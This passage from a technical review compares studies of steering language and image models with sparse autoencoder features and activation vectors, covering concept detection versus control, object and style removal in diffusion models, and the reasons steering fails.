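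In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) scored each steering method separately on detecting a concept and on producing it. They drew 500 concepts for each of four layers in the Gemma 2 models, using labels that another language model had written for SAE features. In the detection test, a method had to separate texts that contain the concept from texts that do not, including some where a related word has a different meaning. In the steering test, a judge rated the model's answers for concept, relevance and fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three, as in Yang and colleagues' work. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning, and mean-difference vectors were among the best detectors. SAE features were not competitive in either test.

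Cassano and colleagues cite this result as evidence that SAEs detect concepts well but steer badly. However, AxBench found that SAEs scored low on both detection and steering. A mislabelled feature would fail both tests, so the low scores could come from the features or their labels.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish the text a feature responds to from its effect on what the model writes. A feature could be active on every mention of baseball and still have little effect on the model's writing. They score both roles using the words that the feature's decoder direction would make more likely if it went straight to the model's output. The input score measures how well these words match the text on which the feature is active, and the output score measures how well they match the text the model writes when the researchers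 inject the feature. Features with high output scores steered significantly better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant. The tests covered only Gemma 2 models and one feature at a time. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports, across several methods and tasks, that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering towards it.

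In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got a more favourable result by choosing and labelling features differently. They searched posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, for features that were active mainly in posts with a particular tag. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum. They also used Arad and colleagues' output score to select features, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. Features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting. Among the selected features, those that recognised a topic accurately were usually useful for steering too.

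The sample is favourable, however, because it includes only the clearest matches from each forum. Prompting also scored higher with these labels than with the old ones, possibly because topics like "baseball" are simpler. In language models, whether recognition predicts control seems to depend on how researchers measure recognition and which features they keep.

### Purity and steerability in an image recogniser

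In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) scored recognition and control for features of a CLIP network, which recognises pictures but does not generate them. They trained an SAE on each of the network's 12 layers, using activations from random noise, and tested a random sample of the features on 50,000 photographs.

The recognition score, purity, is based on the 16 photographs on which a feature has the highest average activation. The feature counts as pure if the text vectors of these photographs' labels have an average cosine similarity above 0.75. To test steerability, the researchers added a multiple of the feature's decoder direction while the network processed 32 photographs on which the feature had been inactive. The feature counts as steerable if all 32 then receive the most common label among its top photographs.

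A very large share of the features were pure, but fewer were steerable, mostly in the early and middle layers. Part of the gap comes from the strict steering rule, which requires a feature to change the label of all 32 photographs. A feature with an independent 95% chance of changing each label would succeed on all 32 only 19% of the time. The test also doesn't measure side effects, since a recogniser produces no picture that steering could damage.

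### Four SAE methods for removing objects

Cassano and colleagues tested four SAE methods on image generators. SAeUron, SAEmnesia and G-SAE work on the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas. SAEmnesia is an earlier method by members of Cassano's team, and G-SAE is a supervised design the team adapted from language models. The fourth uses Surkov and colleagues' SAE for block up.0.1 of SDXL Turbo.

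All four methods push the activations away from the concept wherever its features are active. G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo method subtract a multiple of the decoder direction. SAeUron and SAEmnesia reverse the feature's value using SAeUron's rule, with a multiplier $\gamma$ between −1 and −30. In the earlier example, where the feature has a value of 3 and an average of 2, a multiplier of −1 changes the value to −6, and a multiplier of −15 changes it to −90.

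To see how far this moves the activations, the researchers generated a picture of each object with and without steering. They compared both the individual numbers in the activations and the activations' lengths. The first two rows below use the middle multiplier for each method, and all values are percentages:

| | SAeUron | SAEmnesia | G-SAE | SDXL Turbo SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers outside the normal range | 27.6 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 83.7 |
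| Lengths outside the normal range | 51.3 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Pictures with artefacts, steering | 57.0 | 49.8 | 43.1 | 61.0 |
| Pictures with artefacts, patch replacement | 16.3 | 15.5 | 22.5 | 8.0 |
| Object removed, steering | 87.2 | 94.7 | 78.1 | 13.9 |
| Object removed, patch replacement | 85.4 | 91.4 | 94.0 | 14.4 |
| Styles kept, steering | 74.1 | 88.5 | 95.6 | – |
| Styles kept, patch replacement | 86.6 | 98.0 | 95.9 | – |

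Normal activations have a length of about 100, while some steered ones reach 1,000. Without steering, only 2% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% of those from SDXL Turbo had artefacts. A vision-language model counted these by checking for gross damage: large patches that break with the surrounding style, nearly uniform pictures, and faint silhouettes on a flat background.

SAeUron removed the object from 87.2% of pictures but left artefacts in 57.0%. If both rates apply to the same pictures, at least 44% of them count as successful removals despite having artefacts. Using a weaker multiplier does not easily solve this, because in example pictures of horses, weak steering leaves the horse in place and strong steering ruins the image.

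The comparison also gives some evidence that out-of-distribution activations accompany visible damage. Across the four methods, the artefact rate roughly follows the share of activation values outside the normal range. It does not follow the share of activations with unusual lengths, since almost all of G-SAE's activations have unusual lengths and it produces the fewest artefacts. Four methods are too few to settle which kind of departure matters.

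### Using the SAE only to find the object

Cassano and colleagues then kept the SAE's encoder as a detector and stopped injecting its decoder directions. At each denoising step, their method, patch embedding replacement, does the following:

1. Mark every image position where at least one of the concept's features exceeds its average.
2. Extend the marked region by one position on all sides.
3. Overwrite each marked activation with the activation from a random unmarked position in the same picture.

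Every activation now comes from the generator itself, although it may end up where it would not normally occur. If a horse covers the middle of the grid, for example, its positions receive activations from the grass and the sky. Traces of the object extend beyond the marked positions, so without the second step, the SAeUron version removed only 49.1% of objects.

Replacement lowered the artefact rate for all four methods, to between 8% and 22.5%. With SAeUron and SAEmnesia, it removed slightly fewer objects than steering did, but with G-SAE it removed many more. It also did less harm to unrelated pictures. On prompts for other objects, the FID was 50.6 with SAeUron's steering and 34.9 with replacement.

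Human ratings showed a larger improvement than the vision-language model's ratings. In the 150-picture comparison described earlier, replacing patches instead of steering with SAEmnesia cut the artefact rate from 90.7% to 10.0% in the human ratings, but only from 39.5% to 14.0% in the model's. In a second test, 26 people compared pairs of pictures. They preferred replacement in 74.8% of 1,183 judgements and SAEmnesia in 3.6%. In 231 of the other 256 judgements, they rated both pictures as bad, so replacement often failed as well.

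The improvement also varied between objects. With SAeUron, replacement reduced the artefact rate for birds from 98.0% to 3.9%. The rate for dogs fell only from 56.9% to 52.9%, and the rate for humans stayed at 31.4%. The researchers attribute similar differences with SAEmnesia to how well the SAE detects each object. That explanation weakens their general claim that SAEs detect concepts reliably. The direct evidence for that claim is a set of masks laid over example pictures. For nudity, replacement with SAEmnesia left artefacts in 39.7% of pictures, compared with 98% for steering.

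On SDXL Turbo, steering damaged 61% of the pictures and removed the object from only 13.9%. Replacement damaged 8% and removed the object from 14.4%. Because replacement removed so few objects, its low damage rate is not evidence that it removes them cleanly. The accuracy figures for this model are also less certain, because nobody had fine-tuned it on UnlearnCanvas.

The experiment tests only removal. Copying pieces of the background over a horse can remove it, but this method cannot add a concept, such as a hat on a person. The steering failures also come from large negative multipliers, whereas adding a concept requires positive values, which occur in the SAE's training. Cassano and colleagues conclude that sparse features are not inherently suitable as controls. Their results support this for strong suppression, but the experiment did not test whether the same features can add an object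 at moderate strength.

### Optimised pictures and steered pictures

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, used SAeUron's SAE to compare what a feature responds to with what it produces. They started with a compressed picture $x$ and changed it by gradient ascent to raise the feature's value:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\;\big[\,z_i(a_t x + b_t\epsilon) - R(x)\,\big].$$

$z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ when the generator processes the noisy picture at step $t$. The penalty $R$ discourages fine noise and values that the image decoder rarely receives. The researchers also tried leaving out the noise $\epsilon$ and kept whichever result was better. The optimisation changes the picture to activate the feature, while steering adds the feature's decoder direction to see how the picture changes.

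For feature 9984, optimisation and steering gave very different results. The optimised pictures all show strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The pictures that naturally activate the feature most share this diagonal composition, but have no object or texture in common. Steering with the feature produced grey-beige pictures with no consistent diagonal. Feature 10331 responds to human figures. These appeared in its optimised pictures at two of the three denoising steps tested, but steering mostly produced a uniform grey-blue.

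These are two selected features in one layer, judged by eye. Szokalski and Modrzejewski added the decoder direction at 500 times the feature's highest value in the SAE's training data. They had chosen this strength using other features, most of which had no visible effect at lower strengths. A uniform grey picture might therefore only mean that the activations were far outside their normal range. However, one of those other features, number 27, produced a clear picture of flowers at 1,000 times its highest value.

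The optimisation also depends on steering, because it starts from the steered picture. When the researchers started from random noise instead, they got only noise. They did not compare the steered picture with an unrelated picture as a starting point, so it is unclear how much the feature's own effect contributed. Steering with single channels, without an SAE, was also uninformative in both their examples, so the problem may not be specific to SAE features.

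### D-Scope: choosing one feature from a text query

Xu and colleagues ran the largest test of using SAE features to add an attribute, trying 1,000 edits on diffusion transformers. They trained 150 SAEs, each with 18,432 features, on two one-step generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The SAEs covered five layers, three sparsity rules and five ways of preparing the input.

An SAE could reconstruct activations well without producing a useful catalogue of features. One SAE on an early Nitro layer explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations, but only 1.5% of its features were in use near the end of training. D-Scope's searchable index includes only features active in at least 64 of 10,000 pictures. For the 30 SAEs used for steering, the index ranged from 373 to 18,298 features. Setting the SAE's initial offset to the average activation enlarged the smaller indexes and usually improved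 steering, but enlarging an index that already held more than 12,000 features gave no consistent benefit.

To find a feature for "red dress", D-Scope passes each feature's 64 most active image patches through SigLIP 2 and averages the resulting vectors, giving more weight to patches with higher activation. Direct retrieval picks the feature whose average is closest to the text vector for "red dress", but this may be a feature for dresses in general. Contrastive retrieval therefore subtracts the text vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" before searching.

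The effect appears in a two-number example where the first number stands for dresses and the second for redness, "red dress" has the vector $(0.8, 0.6)$, and "dress" has $(1, 0)$. Direct retrieval gives a dress feature at $(1, 0)$ a score of 0.8 and a redness feature at $(0, 1)$ a score of 0.6, so it picks the dress feature. Subtracting the "dress" vector from the "red dress" vector gives $(-0.2, 0.6)$, or about $(-0.32, 0.95)$ after rescaling to length 1. With this vector, the dress feature scores −0.32 and the redness feature 0.95, so retrieval picks the redness feature.

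D-Scope then adds the chosen feature's decoder direction inside the dress region, using the masked update from the start of the report. The researchers measured the typical activation length on 200 unsteered pictures and tried ten strengths, from 0.05 to 1.5 times that length. The edits cover 100 concepts, divided equally among colour, material, texture, local appearance, and state or shape. Each concept has five prompts that leave the attribute open and five that name a competing one. For example, the vector for a rose in full bloom has to work on prompts for both "a single rose" and "a closed rose bud".

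As a benchmark, Xu and colleagues also built a vector from paired activations. They generated the original picture and the requested one from the same noise, averaged the activations in the target region of each, and took the difference. Unlike retrieval, this method requires generating the requested picture first.

The table shows the average gain in SigLIP 2 similarity inside the target region, in thousandths, and the change outside it (LPIPS). The retrieval rows are averages over 15 SAEs. SANA is a slower model that takes more denoising steps and uses the SAEs from SANA-Sprint.

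| | SANA-Sprint: gain | Change outside | Nitro: gain | Change outside | SANA: gain | Change outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct retrieval | 21.8 | 0.161 | 17.9 | 0.058 | 19.8 | 0.222 |
| Contrastive retrieval | 30.6 | 0.160 | 19.9 | 0.052 | 28.4 | 0.239 |
| Vector from paired activations | 38.8 | 0.147 | 29.0 | 0.060 | 34.8 | 0.219 |
| New prompt, no steering | 37.9 | 0.393 | 36.4 | 0.290 | 39.3 | 0.421 |

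With contrastive retrieval, the best SAE reached 86% of the paired vector's gain on SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78% on Nitro. Colours and textures were easier to change than states or shapes, such as whether an umbrella is open. Both kinds of vector changed the surroundings much less than a new prompt did.

### Why better target scores did not protect the surroundings

Contrastive retrieval gave a higher target score than direct retrieval for all 15 SAEs on each of the three models. It reduced the change outside the region for 8 of the 15 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and 14 on Nitro, but increased it for all 15 on SANA.

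Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens because retrieval uses only the patches that activate a feature, while the effect on the surroundings depends on what the decoder direction adds. Two features could respond equally well to red fabric, but one might also shift the lighting when added, and their top patches would not show this difference. The mask does not prevent effects outside the dress, because later layers let patches inside it exchange information with patches outside it.

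The rule for choosing the steering strength may also contribute. For each edit and random seed, it selected the strength with the highest target score, regardless of how much the surroundings changed. If a better-matched feature keeps raising the target score at strengths where a poorer one has stopped helping, the rule selects a higher strength for the better-matched feature, and the surroundings change more. Comparing features at strengths that change the surroundings equally would separate this effect from the choice of feature.

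### How much the D-Scope scores can show

Choosing the best of ten strengths by the reported score makes every steering method look better. Suppose a useless vector changed the score randomly and independently at each strength, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 thousandths. The best of the ten changes would average about +15 thousandths. Real scores at neighbouring strengths are probably correlated, so the inflation should be smaller. Still, a positive average gain is weak evidence by itself.

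The paired vector benefits from the same rule, so the 86% figure treats both methods alike. But adding an equal bonus to both gains pushes their ratio towards 1. If selection accounted for 10 thousandths of each gain on SANA-Sprint, the best SAE's share would fall from 86% to 81%. The new prompt involved no choice of strength, which may help explain why the paired vector scored slightly higher than the prompt on that model. The prompt also rearranged the picture, so the object may have moved out of the region that SigLIP 2 scored.

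The experiment uses SigLIP 2 to find the feature, choose its strength and score the result. If SigLIP 2 did not distinguish red fabric from shiny fabric, retrieval might pick a feature for shininess, and a shiny dress would then score well. A feature still has to change the picture to raise the score, so the test is not completely circular. Scoring the same pictures with a different network or with human judges would show how much of the gain depends on SigLIP 2.

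The mean gain also does not show how often edits succeed, since a few large changes can give the same average as many small ones. The new prompt's gain of 38 on SANA-Sprint gives a rough sense of scale, but it does not show how many single-feature edits a person would accept. The benchmark does not measure damage inside the target region, and it does not use a random vector or an unrelated feature as a control.

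Xu and colleagues included a control in a smaller experiment on suppressing ten artistic styles. They chose one feature per style by its activation and reversed it with SAeUron's rule at $\gamma = -1$. They picked the SAE that suppressed the target styles most while keeping at least 90% accuracy on other styles and on objects. The chosen features suppressed the target style in 53.8% of pictures on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro. The control, a feature for a different style, did so in only 3.5% and 1.2%, which is good evidence that the effects are specific.

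One SAE on SANA-Sprint suppressed the target style in 89.0% of pictures, but the control, which used the wrong feature, still suppressed it in 49.5%. Accuracy on other styles also fell to 52.6%. Much of the SAE's apparent success was probably due to general damage to the pictures.

Even with the selected SAEs, results differed enormously between styles:

| Target style suppressed | SANA-Sprint | Nitro |
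|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Ukiyo-e | 75.0% | 2.5% |
| Neon lines | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| Pop art | 5.0% | 92.5% |
| Red and blue ink | 5.0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 40 pictures, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The researchers selected every feature with SAeUron's activation score, but a high score did not ensure control. A style that was easy to suppress in one generator could be almost impossible to suppress in the other.

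A feature can also recognise a concept very well. Xu and colleagues used 77 labelled pictures to select a nudity feature from a SANA-Sprint SAE. On 118 new pictures, the feature was more active in a randomly chosen nude picture than in a randomly chosen one without nudity 98% of the time. They used the feature only for detection, so the result doesn't show whether it could add or remove nudity.

### Comparing the image studies

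Cassano and colleagues found that steering with SAE features damages about half of the pictures, while Xu and colleagues found that a single feature can achieve most of the gain of a vector built for the edit. Both findings can be right because the experiments used very different steering strengths. D-Scope adds a vector at most 1.5 times as long as a typical activation, so a typical activation can become at most 2.5 times as long. Cassano and colleagues measured some activations at about ten times their normal length.

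The tasks also differ. Removing a horse means replacing a whole object with something plausible, whereas turning a dress red changes an object that is already there. D-Scope's style experiment falls in between. Mildly reversing one feature suppressed about half of the styles and mostly preserved everything else, which fits Cassano and colleagues' finding that weak suppression is often incomplete.

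The two studies also count different kinds of harm. A red but badly blotched dress could score well in D-Scope if SigLIP 2 still recognised it, but Cassano and colleagues would count it as an artefact. They did not measure how well a feature adds a concept to a picture. Applying both measures to the same pictures, over the same range of steering strengths, would show whether the studies actually disagree.

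The style controls show that some features have specific effects on the picture, but the failures on neon lines and ukiyo-e show that selecting a feature by its activation is not enough to ensure that it controls generation. Suresh and colleagues scored both recognition and control for a large set of features in an image recogniser. None of the three generator studies did this, so their results don't establish what proportion of recognisable features also control an image generator.

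## Why a valid feature can fail to steer

Xu and colleagues tried to suppress styles using features that respond to them. In one generator, this suppressed mosaic in every picture but neon lines in almost none. Several plausible mechanisms could produce such failures, but most of the direct evidence for them comes from language models and image recognisers rather than image generators.

### Reading and writing directions

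Suppose an activation has two numbers, which depend on a concept $c$ and on something unrelated, $n$, such as the brightness of the background:

$$x = (c + n,\; n).$$

The probe $(1, -1)$ recovers $c$ exactly, because its dot product with $x$ is $(c+n) - n = c$. Adding the same vector to the activation gives $(c+n+1,\; n-1)$. The second number is the new background value, and subtracting it from the first gives $c+2$, so the vector has raised the concept by 2 and darkened the background by 1. Adding $(1, 0)$ instead gives $(c+n+1,\; n)$, which raises $c$ by 1 and leaves $n$ unchanged.

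The probe needs its −1 to cancel the background, and that −1 does harm when it is added. The encoder and decoder of an SAE differ for the same reason. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes two directions per concept in vision networks, one for finding where the concept is present and one for how the prediction responds when its presence varies. (Confusingly, it calls the first the decoding direction, while an SAE reads with its encoder.)

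Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that decoders often give weight to sources with no relevant signal, simply to cancel noise. It applies a correction called the Haufe transformation, which for a single probe $w$ is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the concept. If $c$ and $n$ are independent and both have variance 1, then

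$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the right vector for writing. If $c$ and $n$ have a covariance of 0.5 instead, the result is $(1.5, 0.5)$, which raises $c$ by 1 but also brightens the background by 0.5. Mean-difference vectors have the same strength and the same weakness, since for a yes-or-no concept they are proportional to this corrected vector. White's smile vector, which also changed gender, is an example.

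There is also a theoretical argument for mean-difference vectors. Suppose the later layers read the concept with an unknown linear probe that does better than a constant guess. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju et al., 2026) proves that the difference of averages is the only direction guaranteed to push every such probe the right way. The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not side effects, and it fails if the later layers do not read the concept linearly.

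Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, compared the two kinds of direction on pictures. They used DINOv3, an image recogniser that computes one vector per patch and one summary vector, together with a decoder that turns the patch vectors back into a picture. Their aim was to raise a feature of the summary vector by changing the patches. One method followed the gradient $g$, the change to the patches that raises the feature's value fastest. The other combined the decoder directions $w_k$ of the patch features that contributed most:

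$$v = \sum_k (g^{\top} w_k)\, w_k.$$

If the features varied independently and by equal amounts, this sum over all of them would be the Haufe correction applied to $g$. Gu and colleagues tested 128 features on bird photographs, then fed each edited picture back into DINOv3 to see whether the feature's value had risen. When they steered with the gradient, the pictures collapsed once the added vector exceeded 1% of the combined length of the patch vectors. The combined decoder directions worked over a much wider range and reached a higher peak. Combinations of more than 32 patch features also changed other features less.

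The difference looks smaller in image generators. When Konovalova and colleagues steered Flux.1 with a classifier's weights, they removed only slightly less of Snoopy than with the average difference. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found that adding probe weights could change a model's description of a scene as intended, apparently without breaking the model. A reading direction often overlaps with the writing direction enough to work. Steering with a reading direction by mistake therefore probably explains weak control and side effects better than it explains total failure. It also can't easily explain the failures in D-Scope, which already injects decoder directions.

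### Properties that occur together

A feature's label may be wrong even when its decoder direction works correctly. Researchers usually name a feature after the pictures that activate it most, and those pictures may have several properties in common. Gu and colleagues describe a feature whose top pictures show birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have tracked the tail's pose, its prominence or whether the bird was flying. When they increased the feature's activation and decoded the result, the tail turned whiter, which suggests that the feature tracks colour.

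Their method, RecSAEI, multiplies a feature's value $z_k$ by a factor $\gamma$ by adding $(\gamma-1)\,z_k w_k$ to the patches where the feature is most active. To test whether the resulting pictures help to explain features, they chose 1,000 features and, for each, five pairs of similar photographs that activated it very differently. The language model GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the photograph with the higher activation, so guessing would give 50%. It saw different kinds of evidence about the feature, with these accuracies in per cent:

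| Evidence shown | Birds, DINOv3 | Cars, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top pictures | 66.3 | 65.5 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top pictures and interventions | 68.2 | 66.0 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top and low-activation pictures | 73.0 | 69.4 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three | 74.8 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

The bird and car datasets have categories that differ only in fine details. Adding interventions to the other two kinds of evidence raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network. The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. Adding interventions to top pictures alone lowered it from 74.7% to 71.4%. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are coarser, which makes the task easier without interventions. That explains a small gain better than a loss. The edited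 pictures may have misled the judge, either because the decoder drew them badly or because these features produce something other than what they respond to.

Pictures with low activation helped far more than interventions did, and finding them takes only a search. The pictures with the highest activation are therefore a poor basis for a label on their own, even before anyone tries to steer.

Steering along a feature's own decoder direction does not reliably control even that feature. Gu and colleagues found that the feature's value moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases for single patch features, and in 87.0% for summary features steered through a combination of patch features. They attribute the shortfall to limitations of both the SAE and the picture decoder.

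Some features of image generators are easy to mislabel in the same way. Tinaz and colleagues found features in Stable Diffusion that respond to a fixed region, such as a corner or a horizontal line, whatever the picture shows. If the pictures that most strongly activated a feature for the top of the frame were mostly landscapes, someone might well label it "sky". Better labels also improved control in D-Scope, where contrastive retrieval beat direct retrieval on the target score for every SAE. This is good evidence that misleading labels cause some failures in image generators, but the remaining gap between single features and paired vectors must have other causes too.

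Concept directions can still overlap when every label is right. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of a network that has to fit three independent concepts into two dimensions, where their directions cannot all be perpendicular. If they are 120 degrees apart, one step along the first lowers the dot product with each of the others by half a step. Real activations have far more dimensions but also hold far more concepts.

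### Large additions crowd out everything else

Transformer blocks rescale each activation to a standard length before they use it. Take an activation $(3, 4)$, where the first number represents the concept and the second represents everything else in the picture. Adding $\alpha(1, 0)$ and rescaling to length 1 gives:

| $\alpha$ | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) |
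| 5 | (8, 4) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| 50 | (53, 4) | (1.00, 0.08) |

The second number has fallen by nine-tenths, even though nothing was subtracted from it. Raising $\alpha$ above 5 strengthens the concept only a little, because its value can't exceed 1. The damage also continues in later layers, because each block adds its update to the unscaled activation, and an update of ordinary size barely changes $(53, 4)$.

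Restoring the activation's original length does not solve the problem. In the toy example, shrinking $(53, 4)$ back to length 5 gives $(4.99, 0.38)$, which has the same angle, so the rest of the picture is just as faint relative to the concept. The LessWrong post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* notes that methods which rotate activations without changing their length assume that good steering requires keeping the length exactly, and that the methods' developers had not tested this assumption enough.

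The arithmetic holds for any layer that normalises in this way, but it may not explain a particular ruined picture. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) tested DMD2, a one-step image generator, and found that stronger steering made pictures of bananas blurrier. A vector that crowded out detail would be expected to cause blurring, but other kinds of damage could cause it too.

Deng and colleagues tested concept vectors in multimodal language models, which take a picture as input and answer in text. They added the vectors while the models described pictures. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 1 made the models mention the concept more often. At a strength of 5, the text became even more similar to the concept, but in the last layers the success rate collapsed and the output was no longer a coherent description.

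Results from music generation are more reassuring. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) measured the quality of steered tracks across a calibrated range of strengths. Even at the maximum, the quality score stayed within 0.16 of its unsteered value of 7.40. Steering only selected layers caused almost no loss, while steering all of them lowered quality as strength increased. The paper credits the design of transformers with softening the effect of unfamiliar activations. Normalisation could contribute by keeping the lengths of the activations that later layers receive within a normal range. It would then protect the picture from moderate additions but still erase the other content under very large ones.

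### The wrong layer or the wrong step

A network can hold information at a layer where changing it has no effect on the output. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the concepts a model represents from those its output relies on. For instance, a model that scores job applications might represent each applicant's gender without using it to compute the score. A probe for gender would then be accurate, but a steering vector along a direction that the score doesn't depend on would not change the score.

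In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that a trained probe classified the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa proposes a better predictor of where steering works, $A_{\text{lin}}$, which requires no training. The model's output matrix normally converts the last layer's activations into scores for the next word. Billa applies it directly to an earlier layer's activations, and $A_{\text{lin}}$ is the share of prompts for which the correct word already gets the highest score.

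The reasoning is that the output is roughly linear in the activation. If $C$ stands for the final conversion into word scores and $d$ for the steering vector, then

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d),$$

so steering works if $C(d)$ favours the intended word. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and five models, the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ of any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. To turn answers about London into answers about Paris in Gemma, Billa steered at layer 22, where $A_{\text{lin}}$ was 0.20. The model then completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The middle layer, a common default, had an $A_{\text{lin}}$ of zero, and steering there did nothing.

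Part of this correlation is easy to achieve, because concepts with an $A_{\text{lin}}$ near zero also have effects near zero. Among concepts with an $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher on three others. For geography questions, the recommended layer gave only 0.1% of the best layer's effect. An image generator has no vocabulary and predicts noise or velocity, so $A_{\text{lin}}$ does not transfer to it directly.

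For image generators, researchers mostly find which layer to steer by trial. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) tested six layers of Stable Diffusion's text encoder and chose the ninth. It warns that this choice is specific to its task and model. Researchers also can't simply move a feature to another layer. *SharedSAE* (2026) points out that separate SAEs for separate blocks do not keep the same feature identities, so feature 512 in one block has no connection with feature 512 in the next.

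Yamamoto and colleagues examined more systematically where Stable Diffusion 3.5 determines an attribute. Components in the earliest blocks mattered for every attribute they examined, from render style to wetness, while the other important components varied by attribute. The right time to steer also varies. Their oracle could answer questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint well at step 6 of 28. Its answers about texture, clothing and colour improved substantially at later steps, and its answers about the number of objects improved mainly between steps 13 and 21.

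These times are not a direct guide to when to steer. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) found that activations predict the final class of a picture even when the picture is still very noisy, so an early intervention has something to act on. Late in the process, though, a feature can describe part of the picture that was settled many steps earlier, as Tinaz and colleagues' object features did at the final step. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that layout and object identity become fixed around the middle of the process. After that, steering with a valid feature for "hat on the left" may come too late to have an effect.

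Steering may fail even at the right layer and step. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) tries to improve the quality of generated video by changing one unusually large number in selected activations. Changing a random or only moderately large number instead had a negligible or harmful effect, and applying the change at different positions lowered overall quality. Improving quality is a different task from adding a concept, but the results show that steering can depend heavily on which number is changed and at which positions.

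Steering at the wrong layer or step is the proposed cause with the strongest support in image generators. In both U-Nets and diffusion transformers, changing the layer or step has made successful steering fail, even though the vectors were otherwise computed in the same way.

### A scene with no room for the concept

The image itself may also prevent a concept from appearing. Bau and colleagues' door units produced doors on buildings but not in the sky. In a related test, Deng and colleagues injected vectors for objects into their multimodal models while the models processed a natural scene without the object, a pure white image or random noise.

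The vectors worked best in natural scenes. With the white image, they raised the score of the object's name more than in either other condition, but the models seldom named the object. With noise, the scores rose less, yet the models named the object more often than with white. A large rise in the score therefore did not guarantee that a model would name the object. Deng and colleagues suggest that the models suppress the object when the image is blank and offers no evidence for it, and that they mistake some of the random texture in the noise for the object. The experiment does not test this explanation.

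Unlike image generators, these models produce text about a fixed input picture, so a vector for "fish" has to compete with evidence that there is no fish. A generator can change the picture to fit the vector, but the prompt and a partly formed layout still limit what fits. A hat, for example, has an obvious place in a portrait but none in a picture of the open sea. The GAN results make it likely that conflict with the context also causes steering to fail in generators. For diffusion models, the evidence is mostly indirect. For example, Surkov and colleagues' local-detail features produced meaningless patterns with an empty prompt but worked in a full scene.

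*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) also found that steering a language model with SAE features was sensitive to context, layer and steering strength. The paper reproduced the basic steering demonstrations with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, but the steering was not reliable enough for safety applications.

### Effects that are not linear

All the explanations so far allow a concept to have a fixed direction, but *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) argues that researchers should not count on this. Hewitt trained a single steering vector $v$ for a language model, together with four strengths $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_4$, so that each $\alpha_i v$ steers the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. Such a vector could not exist if a greater strength only meant more of the same concept.

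In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. This contradicts the idea that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

One objection is that Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, which can exploit quirks of the network that would never affect a mean-difference vector or an SAE feature. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that excludes the optimised vectors, and that they often steer better than averages. The reply is fair, but while the experiments prove that strange directions exist, they don't measure how often ordinary ones behave strangely. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear and objects only to relying on linearity for every concept.

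There is also a good deal of evidence that steering can work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the empirical support for linear directions as overwhelming, but stresses that concepts can overlap. For image generators, *SteeringDiffusion* reports a smooth trade-off between style and content across styles as the strength changes. Its steering changed the style 30–36% more than LoRA did, with similar content preservation and the same number of trained parameters. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* steered Flux.1 [schnell] towards cyberpunk and steampunk styles on 512 prompts, and both styles appeared gradually as the strength rose from 0 to 1.

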